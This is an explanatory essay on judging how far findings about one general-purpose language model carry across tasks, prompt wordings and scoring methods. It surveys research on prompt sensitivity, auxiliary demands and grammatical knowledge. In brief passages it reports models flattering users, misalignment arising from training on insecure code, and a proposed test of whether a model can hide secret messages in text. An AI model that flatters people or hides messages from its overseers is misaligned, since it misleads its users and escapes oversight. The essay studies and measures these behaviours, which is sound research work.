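# Generalising behavioural findings across tasks in one general-purpose AI model

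## One model, many tasks: what a behavioural finding says

A general-purpose language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. The same network, with one fixed set of numerical weights, writes code, answers exam questions, gives advice and operates other software. Researchers study such a model by recording its responses to a limited number of tasks, but most claims about what it can do or how it tends to act go beyond those tasks. Anyone who tests a model before using it needs to judge how far the findings apply to other tasks.

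Suppose a user working through a chemistry quiz with a model insists on a wrong answer. The model keeps to the right one and explains why. The user then pastes in a mediocre essay, and the model praises it as insightful. An observer would call the model candid after seeing only the quiz, but a flatterer after seeing only the essay. The same weights produced both responses, so what can an observer conclude about the model as a whole from either one?

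Measurements also show large gaps between tasks. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measured excessive praise by scoring how much a response praises the user and subtracting the amount that the user's contribution and expected ability warrant. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 0.3% of its responses on chemistry questions, 1.3% on economics questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning. Its rate over the whole test was 12.0%, which is not close to its rate on any of these three subjects. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since chemistry answers are marked right or wrong while moral arguments get a graded mark, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

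### Terms

A behavioural finding is a pattern in a model's outputs, stated with the inputs on which someone observed it. For example, "Claude Sonnet 4.6 over-praises about four in ten pieces of moral reasoning from this test" is a finding. "Claude is a flatterer" is not, because without any stated inputs it is unclear what would count against it. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) ask for the same care with personality questionnaires, because the answers describe a model under one particular system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and may change under another.

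A task is a kind of problem with its own goal and scoring rule, such as translating a word or fixing a software bug. An item is a single question or case within a task, and a prompt template is the fixed wording and layout that a tester puts each item into.

A capability is what a model can do when someone asks it properly and it tries. A propensity is what it tends to do when several responses are open to it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction. More of a capability never hurts, but too much or too little of a propensity can. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of one half, and $500 with a probability of 1%. On average the three options pay $10, $15 and $5. A model that avoids all risk takes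 the first and a reckless one takes the last, so both miss the best option even if both can do the arithmetic.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues imagine a system that is very good at assigning staff to jobs but favours one gender or age group. A tester who mistook its poor rosters for a lack of skill would wrongly expect it to plan badly in tasks that involve no people. Psychologists draw a related distinction between competence and performance, since a person who gets an easy sum wrong can still know how to add. Hagendorff and colleagues apply this distinction to language models. A single success by a sound method is therefore fair evidence of a capability, at least for similar items, while a single failure is much weaker evidence that the capability is missing. To assess a propensity, the tester needs to know how often the behaviour occurs, because one flattering reply is little evidence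 of a tendency to flatter.

A construct is the property a test is meant to measure, as distinct from the score. Reasoning and sycophancy are examples. Sycophancy usually means excessive agreement or flattery, but *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, a 2025 paper, argues that agreement and praise are separate behaviours.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim about the phenomenon being measured. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates four steps: a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the result. In the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right number. Any of these steps can fail. A model may reason well but lose the mark over the format of its answer, or the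 problem may have been in its training data, so that it answers correctly with very little reasoning. Bean and colleagues examined 445 benchmarks with 29 expert reviewers. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured its target, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A high score on a benchmark named after reasoning is therefore first a finding about performance on that benchmark's items, and any claim about reasoning needs a separate argument.

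### What makes a description of behaviour informative

Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) begin *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* with a thought experiment. A laboratory releases the Newformer, a language model whose design has nothing in common with the Transformer, the network behind today's well-known models. It beats every Transformer on the great majority of benchmarks, and independent laboratories confirm the scores. Nobody can afford to train it again, and smaller versions lack its interesting abilities. Many of the tools that researchers built for looking inside Transformers don't work on it. That leaves the text that goes in and the text that comes out, and the three researchers want a way to describe the regularities between them.

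Their formal version starts by treating the model as a function *M*. It takes an input from a set *X*, for instance all strings up to a certain length, together with some randomness from a source *R*, and returns an output in a set *Y*:

*M* : *X* × *R* → *Y*

The randomness is there because models usually sample their words, so one prompt can lead to different answers. A behaviour is another function, which looks at the input alone and predicts some feature of the output from a set *F*:

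*B* : *X* → *F*

The feature can be whatever an observer cares about, such as whether the text will get stuck repeating itself, or how probable it is that a generated picture contains a dog. The worth of the behaviour is then the mutual information between the prediction and the output:

*I*(*M*; *B*) = *H*(*M*) − *H*(*M* | *B*)

Here *H*(*M*) is the entropy of the output, the average uncertainty about it in bits, and *H*(*M* | *B*) is the uncertainty that remains after one learns the prediction. The difference is the amount of information the behaviour gives about the output.

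Suppose half of all prompts are chemistry questions and half are moral reasoning, and we want to predict whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 over-praises in a given response, yes or no. The praise figures then give an overall rate of about 21%, which leaves 0.74 bits of uncertainty per response. Knowing which task the prompt belongs to reduces this to 0.51 bits on average. The rule "rarely in chemistry, often in moral reasoning" therefore removes roughly 0.24 bits, about a third of the uncertainty. A label that applies to every input alike, such as "this model over-praises", removes none for someone who already knows the overall rate, because it gives the same prediction for every response.

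All of these quantities depend on which inputs are sampled. If every prompt were a chemistry question, the same rule would be useless. Holtzman and colleagues also consider sampling uniformly from all possible strings, most of which are gibberish. This suits an engineer who wants to study the whole mechanism, but it is little help to anyone who wants to know what users will encounter.

High mutual information is not enough either. For a model without randomness the most informative behaviour is the model itself, which predicts everything and explains nothing. So they add a price for complexity and look for the behaviour that minimises

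|*C*(*B*)| + *α* · *H*(*M* | *B*)

where |*C*(*B*)| is the length of the behaviour's description in bits and *α* sets how heavily the leftover uncertainty counts. This is also the reason for preferring behaviours that hold across contexts. A separate rule for each prompt would make a catalogue about as long as the thing it describes, whereas a rule that holds in summaries, translations and code needs stating only once, and it gives a prediction for a task that nobody has tried yet.

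The running example is copying, which means reproducing a stretch of the input text in the output. Somebody might first notice that Transformers score well on summarisation, then read the summaries and see that the models handle unfamiliar names correctly. A network can hardly do that without carrying the name over from the article. Copying is a behaviour in that one can predict, given an input with a new name, that the name will reappear letter for letter. The observation led researchers to parts of the network that perform the copying, and from there to parts that continue more abstract patterns and seem to support learning from examples in the prompt.

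A summarisation score would not have revealed any of this, because it measures how good the summaries are, not how the model produces them. Holtzman and colleagues recall SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, which turned out to be solvable by systems that read only one of the two sentences. A discrepancy between two benchmark scores can show researchers where to look, but someone then has to read the outputs. Once researchers have described a behaviour, they can test for it across different tasks. If a model can hide a secret message in its text, for example, it is worth testing whether it can do so in both a poem and working code.

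### Why one set of weights behaves in many ways

Developers train an assistant in stages. During pre-training, the network learns to predict how a text continues, using a vast collection of texts by novelists, programmers, forum users and politicians. Predicting the next line of a forum quarrel relies on different patterns from predicting the next move in a chess record or the next step in a worked sum. This stage does not favour one style of writing for all purposes.

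The prompt then narrows down which task the model performs. GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, would summarise an article if someone put "TL;DR" after it, since people on the internet write that before a summary. It would translate if the prompt used the labels "French sentence:" and "English sentence:". Nobody had trained it for either task, and the text itself indicated which one to perform. A tester who means only to rephrase a prompt can therefore change the task.

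Developers then post-train the network on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting the weights towards the replies they prefer. This gives the network a default way of responding, but people disagree about what kind of thing that default is.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pre-training teaches the network to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, so characters that would have given that reply gain weight and the others lose it. One can then predict the system's behaviour on a new task by asking what the Assistant would do. This account explains why training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people, since writing such code unasked suggests malice. The effect goes away if the training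 prompts explicitly request insecure code, which on this account is because writing it on request suggests only obedience.

If this is right, findings about character should generalise well across tasks. But Marks and colleagues describe a distribution over personas, which the current conversation narrows further, rather than a single coherent persona. A model could therefore be candid in quizzes and flattering about essays without contradicting their hypothesis. They also attribute some strange errors to a poor rendering of the character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 first denied it and then corrected itself, and they suggest that the network was trying to combine two conflicting beliefs about the Assistant. Because the hypothesis is compatible with such varied behaviour, tests of it need to fix the prediction in advance.

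Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, raised one propensity at a time in three models and measured how the others changed. They judged the persona account "directionally correct" but far from exhaustive. The changes partly followed patterns familiar from human personality, but the side effects also depended on how the trait was raised, which the persona account doesn't explain. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* raises a further difficulty. Training on documents about misaligned AI worsened behaviour in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training.

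A rival account relies less on the model's character and more on how its training data was put together. Developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks for different purposes. According to Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, a model can tie a behaviour to accidental features of a chunk, such as mathematical typesetting or a turn of phrase, instead of the principle the developers intended. A model's candour, for example, might be tied to prompts that look like quizzes. Both accounts can be partly true of the same model. The persona account suggests that a finding may not hold when cues about who is speaking and in what role change, while the chunk account suggests that it may not hold when the surface features of the prompt change.

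### How far a claim reaches

Claims based on the same observation can differ a good deal in how far they go beyond it, so it helps to sort them on that basis.

1. New items. The finding holds for other questions of the same task in the same template. Even this needs a fair sample of questions. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam without calculators, whose authors pick numbers that are easy to handle on paper; success there does not show how a model copes with large numbers.
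2. New wording. The finding holds when the request has other words or another layout and the task stays the same. Behaviour that hangs on typesetting fails here.
3. New task. The goal and the scoring rule change, as they do between a chemistry question and a moral argument.
4. New setting of use. The finding holds where people will rely on the model, perhaps in long conversations, with tools and other software around it. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

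Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others. A tendency that shows up in ten different tasks may still vanish when somebody reformats the prompt, if all ten tests used the same template. Each of the two observers has seen only one exchange. The one who watched the quiz has some reason to expect candour on similar questions, but almost no basis for a prediction about essays.

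There is a further distinction, between claims about how models differ from one another and claims about how the tasks of one model hang together:

- Between models: the models that over-praise least overall also over-praise least on moral reasoning.
- Within one model: a model that seldom over-praises chemistry answers will seldom over-praise moral arguments.

The between-model claim is true for three of the models that Vennemeyer and colleagues tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash have overall rates of 12.0%, 15.1% and 32.3%, and they keep that order on moral reasoning, with 41.9%, 53.9% and 67.7%. Some agreement was expected because the overall rates include the moral-reasoning responses. The within-model claim fails badly for Claude, at 0.3% against 41.9% on moral reasoning. A buyer could use the ranking to choose among the three models, but someone who has already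 chosen Claude and wants to know how it will treat an essay learns little from it, because correlations across many models do not establish how tasks are related within one.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues contrast techniques that derive a construct from a whole population of models and benchmarks with newer ones that assess a single model. The newer techniques first rate what each test item demands, then place the model according to which items it gets right and wrong, so the result does not depend on which other models were tested.

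## Vary the wording and answer format while the task stays the same

Testing a finding under new wording takes less work than testing it on a new task, because the tester already has the items and the scoring rule and only needs other prompt templates. Even a simple quiz is worth testing this way. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, found that the template typically has more influence than the question on the scores from which a model picks its next word. With only one template, a tester can't tell how much of a result is due to the model and how much to the wording of the prompt.

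### Running every item under every template

The tester collects templates that ask for the same thing, runs every item under each template with the same settings, and reports both the average and the spread of the scores. If each template got different items, one might look better only because its items were easier.

Predicting which wordings will fail would take less work than testing them, but it doesn't work well yet. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) had language models write nine rewordings for each of 11,469 questions, then tried to predict whether a model would answer each version correctly. On questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA, their best method was right about two-thirds of the time, compared with slightly more than half for always predicting failure.

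It is hard to reword a question without changing its meaning. One question in that dataset asks at which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and the model LLaMA 3.1 correctly answers Khartoum. When a rewording asks at which "geographical location" they meet, the model's reply, Sudan's confluence, counts as an error, although the new question doesn't ask for a city. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, discarded a template that asked what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" is asking for and expected the answer "other location", which nobody could guess without seeing the list of labels. Templates like these make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is.

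*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a stricter way to screen rewrites, in a test of whether models attend first to a living being or to an object. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts under instructions to keep the setting, the numbers and the two options in their original order. Two other models then judged separately whether each rewrite kept the meaning and the constraints, read as natural English and really changed the wording. A rejection by either model excluded the rewrite, which left 262. The researchers made the selection without using the tested models' answers, which avoided the risk of favouring rewrites that gave the steadiest results.

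*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) compares multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open versions of the same question. Switching the answer format changes more than the wording, because a list of options lets a model guess or rule out wrong answers, and on safety items picking a harmless option is not the same as writing a harmless reply. It is therefore better to report the spread across wordings and the spread across answer formats separately.

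### Measures of sensitivity

Let *A*ₗ be a model's average score under template *l*. The standard deviation of these averages shows how far they typically lie from their mean. The best-to-worst gap is the largest *A*ₗ minus the smallest. It is easy to understand, but adding templates can widen it and never narrow it, so a gap from ten templates is not comparable with one from 300.

Rank correlation is about differences between models. The tester ranks *K* models under two templates and writes *d*ₖ for the difference between the two ranks of model *k*. Spearman's formula is then

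*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ *d*ₖ² / (*K*(*K*² − 1))

The result is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. A high value means the ranking does not depend on the template, even if every model scores ten points lower with one template than with another.

All these measures start from template averages, so they miss changes that cancel out. Suppose a model answers four items under three templates, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

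| Item | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.22 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.22 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% | |

The standard deviation and the best-to-worst gap are both zero, so the model looks perfectly robust. Yet it gets each of items A, B and C wrong under one of the templates. The variance per item picks this up. If *s*ⱼₗ is the score on item *j* under template *l*, *s̄*ⱼ is the item's average over the templates and *k* is the number of templates, then

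*v*ⱼ = (1/*k*) Σₗ (*s*ⱼₗ − *s̄*ⱼ)²

Item D has no variance only because the model always fails it. Including such items would make a weak model look steady, so Sadrieh averages over only the items that the model solves under at least one template. That gives 0.22 here, compared with 0.17 for all four items. One can also count an item as correct only if the model gets it right under every paraphrase, as *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) does. The model in the table would then score 0%, even though it solves 75% of the items under at least one template.

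Real measurements show the same pattern in a milder form. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on their accuracy, but it changed the answer on 8% to 23% of the items. Sadrieh compared the best-to-worst gap on single items with the gap between template averages, for four models on 11 datasets. Averaging removed a mean of 54% of the item-level gap, compared with all of it in the small table above.

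### The formatting gaps of 2023

The best-known figures on prompt sensitivity come from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They kept each prompt's wording and changed only capitalisation, punctuation, spacing and the numbering of options. A small grammar generated the variants, for example by changing "Passage:" to "PASSAGE:" or removing its colon. The test covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with a few solved examples in each prompt.

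With ten formats per task, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, was 76 points. On one task, which asks for the type of stereotype in a short passage, removing two colons from the prompt raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. A search over 320 formats found a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

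Testing 320 formats on a thousand items takes 320,000 runs per task. The researchers' tool, FormatSpread, estimates the gap with far fewer:

1. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the accuracy that the format might have.
2. It draws one value from each distribution and runs a small batch of new items with the format that drew the highest value.
3. It updates that format's distribution with the result and repeats the draw.
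4. After half the budget, it searches for the worst format in the same way.

With 51,200 runs it came within one point of the true gap, while splitting the runs evenly among the formats came within four.

Changing the format also changed how the models ranked. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B won by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model would win by at least two points under another. No format was good for all models, and changing one feature at a time did not reliably lead to better formats. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the range of scores across formats, especially when comparing models. They accept a single format when a product uses one fixed prompt, since its users will never encounter the others.

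### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

For most of these results, Sclar and colleagues counted the permitted answer with the highest probability as the model's answer. The gaps were even larger when they instead checked whether the output began with the expected answer. Since the size of the gaps depends on the scoring method, they can't be due to the model alone.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how far the scoring method could explain models' sensitivity to prompt wording. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates each. Conventional scoring compared the probabilities of the options in multiple-choice tests and matched words or expressions in open-ended ones. Word matching gives only half marks to "Fifty years" when the reference answer is "50 years". For comparison, they gave another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question,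 the correct answer and the response, and had it judge whether the two answers meant the same thing.

On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Google's Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% depending on the template under conventional scoring, which uses option probabilities. The standard deviation was 28 points. When its answers were judged by meaning, the model averaged about 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. It had been giving correct answers that conventional scoring missed. For example, one template asks for a whole sentence naming the choice, so the probability of the bare option may be a poor guide to what the model writes.

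The ranking of the four open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) also became more stable, though more on some tests than others. The last column comes from a check in which people marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, option probabilities | Rank correlation, judged by meaning | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
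|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the order of these four models still changed a good deal. Adding the three commercial models raised the correlation to 0.90, probably because the models then differed more in ability, which made their order harder to reverse. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the rules recognise equivalent expressions, rule-based scoring gave the same correlation as the other method, 0.96.

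The older Llama-2-7B-Chat showed the same drop, from a standard deviation of 14 points to under 2, so scoring probably inflated some of the 2023 gaps too. This result doesn't show that the 76-point gap would have vanished, since Sclar and colleagues used other tasks and mostly models without chat training.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely a product of the evaluation. The evidence is good for benchmark averages, but single answers are less steady. Across all six benchmarks, 27% of the questions that people marked got a different mark under at least one of the 12 templates. On GPQA, nearly half did. The markers agreed closely on GPQA, so inconsistent marking can't explain the changes there. Guessing may explain some of them, since on questions this hard a small change in the prompt can switch a model's guess from one option to another.

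### Measurements on 2026 models

These results come from models released up to April 2025, but newer models' scores can also change with the wording. *AlienBench* (2026) scores how far a model's response to an open-ended prompt departs from familiar structures. Across six wordings, mean scores ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and from 3.80 to 6.57 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. When ranked with Opus, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, Astra came last under one rewording and first under another. The rank correlation between those two wordings, calculated from the four models' mean scores, is −0.2.

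String matching can't be the cause, since there is no correct string to match. However, each mean comes from only ten responses, so some of the variation is chance. Rewording a creative prompt can also change the task, since a phrase such as "alien world" may suggest different ideas from its replacement.

By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, which tests whether models put a living being before an object, reports no statistically reliable shift in any of four models across the 262 screened rewrites. Wording has less room to affect the answer when a model chooses which of two things to attend to first than when it invents something. But this test also compares overall rates, so opposite changes on individual prompts could cancel out.

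### Training a model to depend less on wording

Developers can also try to remove the sensitivity by fine-tuning on several phrasings of each instruction. In ordinary training, each phrasing produces a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error, and the training program averages these gradients. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the weights in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two phrasings produced gradients with opposite signs. Averaging cancelled about a fifth of the gradients' size.

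Prompt-TIES computes a separate gradient for each phrasing of the same items and sets the smallest 20% of each gradient's entries to zero. For each weight, it then finds the direction with the larger total and averages only the gradients that point that way. A variant, Prompt-DARE, removes entries at random instead of by size.

He trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others with different kinds of tasks. The comparison here is with ordinary training on shuffled phrasings:

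| Model | Training | Average score | Variance per solvable item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Shuffled phrasings | 52.2 | 0.114 |
| | Prompt-TIES | 50.0 | 0.067 |
| | Prompt-DARE | 48.1 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Shuffled phrasings | 54.8 | 0.124 |
| | Prompt-TIES | 54.1 | 0.056 |
| | Prompt-DARE | 54.0 | 0.056 |

The variance roughly halved, but scores fell by two to four points on Llama and by less than one on Qwen. The method also stores one gradient per phrasing, so ten phrasings need ten times the usual gradient memory. The advantage largely disappeared on two models with 8 billion parameters, where training updated small added matrices instead of all the weights. Across all the training methods, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 34% to 57% of the average score, depending on the model.

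The scores in the table measure word overlap with a reference answer, so they are open to Hua and colleagues' objection. When Sadrieh scored the models by the option they assigned the highest probability, the variance hardly changed. On Llama it went from 0.165 to 0.151 with Prompt-TIES and 0.163 with Prompt-DARE. The training may therefore have affected how the models write their answers more than which answer they rate most probable. But the outputs he read were generally in the right form already, so tidier formatting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Judging the same outputs by meaning would help settle this.

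Consistent answers can also be wrong. In one of his examples, the trained model gave the same wrong answer under every template. A model that ignored its prompt altogether would be perfectly robust to rewording. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, guard against this by changing the request as well as its wording. They asked five models to estimate quantities, varied details that should alter the answer, and made paraphrases by translating each prompt through several languages and back into English. They then divided the variance in the answers into a share due to the request, a share due to the wording and a remainder. The request accounted for about 20% of the variance in the two smallest models and about 50% in the three larger ones. The larger models also reacted more to the wording, so a test of wording alone would have favoured the smaller models,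 whose answers depended less on the request.

### Finding the cause of a difference

When a score changes with the template, the tester can look for the cause in this order:

1. Run the same template again. Repeated runs show how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), four models answered questions in seven equivalent wordings, five times each. Two answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. Even with the random choice of words turned off, reruns differed in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. A difference between templates needs to exceed this background before it requires an explanation.

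2. Score the same outputs again by meaning. A person or a judge model should mark them without knowing which template produced them. If the difference disappears, it was a scoring fault. An early warning is a template under which the scoring program often finds no answer at all. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared five output formats on seven tasks and found that differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether the program could read the answer.

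3. Make the request explicit in every template and run the items again. For the Nile question, this means asking for the name of a city. If the answers now agree, the model had misunderstood the instruction, or the templates had asked for different things. The tester should also look for wording that favours one answer. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, asked models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Mistral-7B recognised 19% of the contradictions under a neutral prompt, 45% when the prompt stressed contradiction and 1% when it stressed uncertainty. Such prompts are not paraphrases of one another.

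4. Try new items and further paraphrases of both templates. If the difference is still there, the wording really does change the model's behaviour, and the finding has to include the wording as a condition.

Suppose a model praises a mediocre essay more often after "What do you think of my essay?" than after "Assess my essay". If the scorer counted a polite opening line as praise, the difference comes from the scoring. If the model took the first question as a request for encouragement, asking for an assessment of quality in both prompts should remove the difference. If the model still praises the essay more often after the friendlier wording, and does the same with other essays, its tendency to flatter depends on how the user asks.

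## Test one ability through several different tasks

Even when a finding holds under many wordings of a single task, whatever that task requires besides the ability being tested can affect the score. To test whether a model has an ability, such as telling good grammar from bad, a tester can choose several tasks that all require it but differ in their other requirements. If the model does well on all the tasks, the ability is the most likely common cause. If it does well on some and badly on others, the differences between the tasks suggest what went wrong.

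The tasks should use the same items so that the tester can compare results item by item. Suppose a model recalls 30 of 50 facts and also uses 30 of the 50 correctly in plans. Both scores are 60%, whether or not the 30 facts are the same. If they are the same, one body of knowledge probably explains both scores. If success on one task had nothing to do with success on the other, the model would succeed on both tasks for only about 18 facts (50 × 0.6 × 0.6).

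### What a task demands besides the ability

An auxiliary demand is anything a task requires beyond the ability of interest. The idea comes from developmental psychology, where a child may fail a reasoning test because the question was confusing or there was too much to remember. Hu and Frank (2024) apply it to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They distinguish auxiliary demands from difficulty. For example, larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, while turning the sums into word problems changes what the model has to do besides arithmetic.

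Hu and Frank tested 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion weights, in a more demanding and a less demanding way. In one item, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though $3 is the tempting answer. For the more demanding test, the model had to write the price, while for the less demanding one, Hu and Frank checked which of the two answers it gave a higher probability. For grammar, they either asked the model which of two sentences was more correct or, less demandingly, compared the probabilities it gave to the sentences.

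The less demanding method generally gave higher scores, and the gap tended to shrink as models grew. The link between gap and model size was statistically reliable for three of the four abilities tested, but not for trick questions like the one about the coat. A small model's failure may therefore show only that it can't handle the format, and a comparison between large and small models may partly measure how well they handle it.

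People face such demands too. Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, gave 120 people short puzzles about who had kissed, hugged or greeted whom. Those who could reread the statements while answering got 85% right, while those who saw the question only after reading them got 73%. GPT-4 scored between the two groups, so whether people outperformed it depended on the procedure. GPT-5 beat both groups. Llama-2-70B did worse than people in its written answers, yet it assigned the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one on every item.

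### One set of concepts, three tasks

The design also works when the tasks have no right answers. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) studied how people and models organise 30 concepts, half of them tools and half reptiles or amphibians. They used three tasks: listing each thing's features, choosing which of two things is more like a third, and rating the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7.

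The researchers used each task to build a map of the concepts, with similar concepts close together. They then fitted one map onto another and calculated how much of the variation in one map's distances the other explained.

| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and choices | 96% | 72% |
| Features and ratings | 84% | under 50% |
| Choices and ratings | 72% | under 50% |

People's answers agreed even though the feature lists came from Dutch-speaking Belgians and the other answers from Americans. Suresh and colleagues suggest that a language model may lack a stable conceptual core because it computes each word's representation from the surrounding text.

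GPT-3 may also just have been bad at putting similarity on a seven-point scale, which would be an auxiliary demand. Its feature lists and choices both matched the human maps fairly well, at 69% to 89%, while its ratings matched them at only 14% to 51%. Asking it to rate something with known answers, such as the relative sizes of animals, would have helped to settle this. GPT-3 is several generations old, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

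### The dispute over grammatical knowledge

Researchers have argued for years over whether language models know grammar, largely because they disagree about which task is the right test. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models directly whether sentences were grammatically correct. Each model judged 80 sentences, covering eight points of grammar, ten times each. Accuracy was between 56% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models answered yes about three-quarters of the time, and none beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences, where native speakers did far better. Dentella and her colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules.

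Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that this question also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the point of grammar being tested, called a minimal pair, and checked which of the two the model assigned a higher probability. With this method, the models scored at or near the maximum on everything except sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, which people also judged poorly.

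They also repeated the direct question with the exact instructions people had received, which allowed only two answers. The bias towards yes disappeared in three of the four models. Two of the original models still scored near chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people. The answer format therefore explains some of the 2023 result, but not the older models' low accuracy.

In their *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), Leivada, Günther and Dentella pointed out that a person can judge a sentence without seeing a second sentence to compare it with. They argued that if probability reflects grammaticality, a probability cut-off should separate good sentences from bad ones. The best cut-off they could find sorted only 58% to 60% of the sentences correctly. They also found that a reply consisting of a sentence about John and Karen followed by the letter C had been wrongly scored as correct.

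Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain how a model can do well on pairs and still have no usable cut-off. The probability of a sentence depends on its message as well as its grammar. Let *P*(*m*) be the probability that somebody wants to express message *m*, *ε* the chance of making a slip, and *K* the number of different slips they could make. Then, roughly,

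*P*(correct sentence) ≈ *P*(*m*) · (1 − *ε*)

*P*(same sentence with one slip) ≈ *P*(*m*) · (1 − *ε*) · *ε*/*K*

Dividing the probability of the correct sentence by that of its faulty partner cancels *P*(*m*), the probability of their shared message, and leaves *K*/*ε*, where *K* is the number of possible slips and *ε* is the slip rate. With 100 possible slips and a slip rate of 1%, the correct sentence is 10,000 times as probable as its partner. The message probabilities don't cancel between unrelated sentences, and one message can easily be a million times as common as another, so a faulty sentence about something ordinary can be more probable than a correct one about something rare. For example, GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", because people seldom write about several moons.

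The measurements fit this account. GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B gave the correct sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs. When Hu and colleagues mixed all the sentences together, no probability-based score ranked a random correct sentence above a random faulty one more than 75% of the time, even when corrected for length and word frequency. The lack of a cut-off between correct and faulty sentences is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks grammatical knowledge.

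Not every drop in probability is due to grammar. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) changed the endings of ordinary sentences, such as one about craving a glass of cold water. Across eight models, absurd endings such as "cold laptops" lowered the probability more than the ungrammatical "water cold" did, and merely odd endings such as "cold tears" lowered it about as much as bad grammar. But replacing "water" with "laptops" also changes the message, so the account by Hu and colleagues predicts a drop there too. The experiment is a good reason to match the meaning closely within each pair, but a weaker objection to pairs that are already matched.

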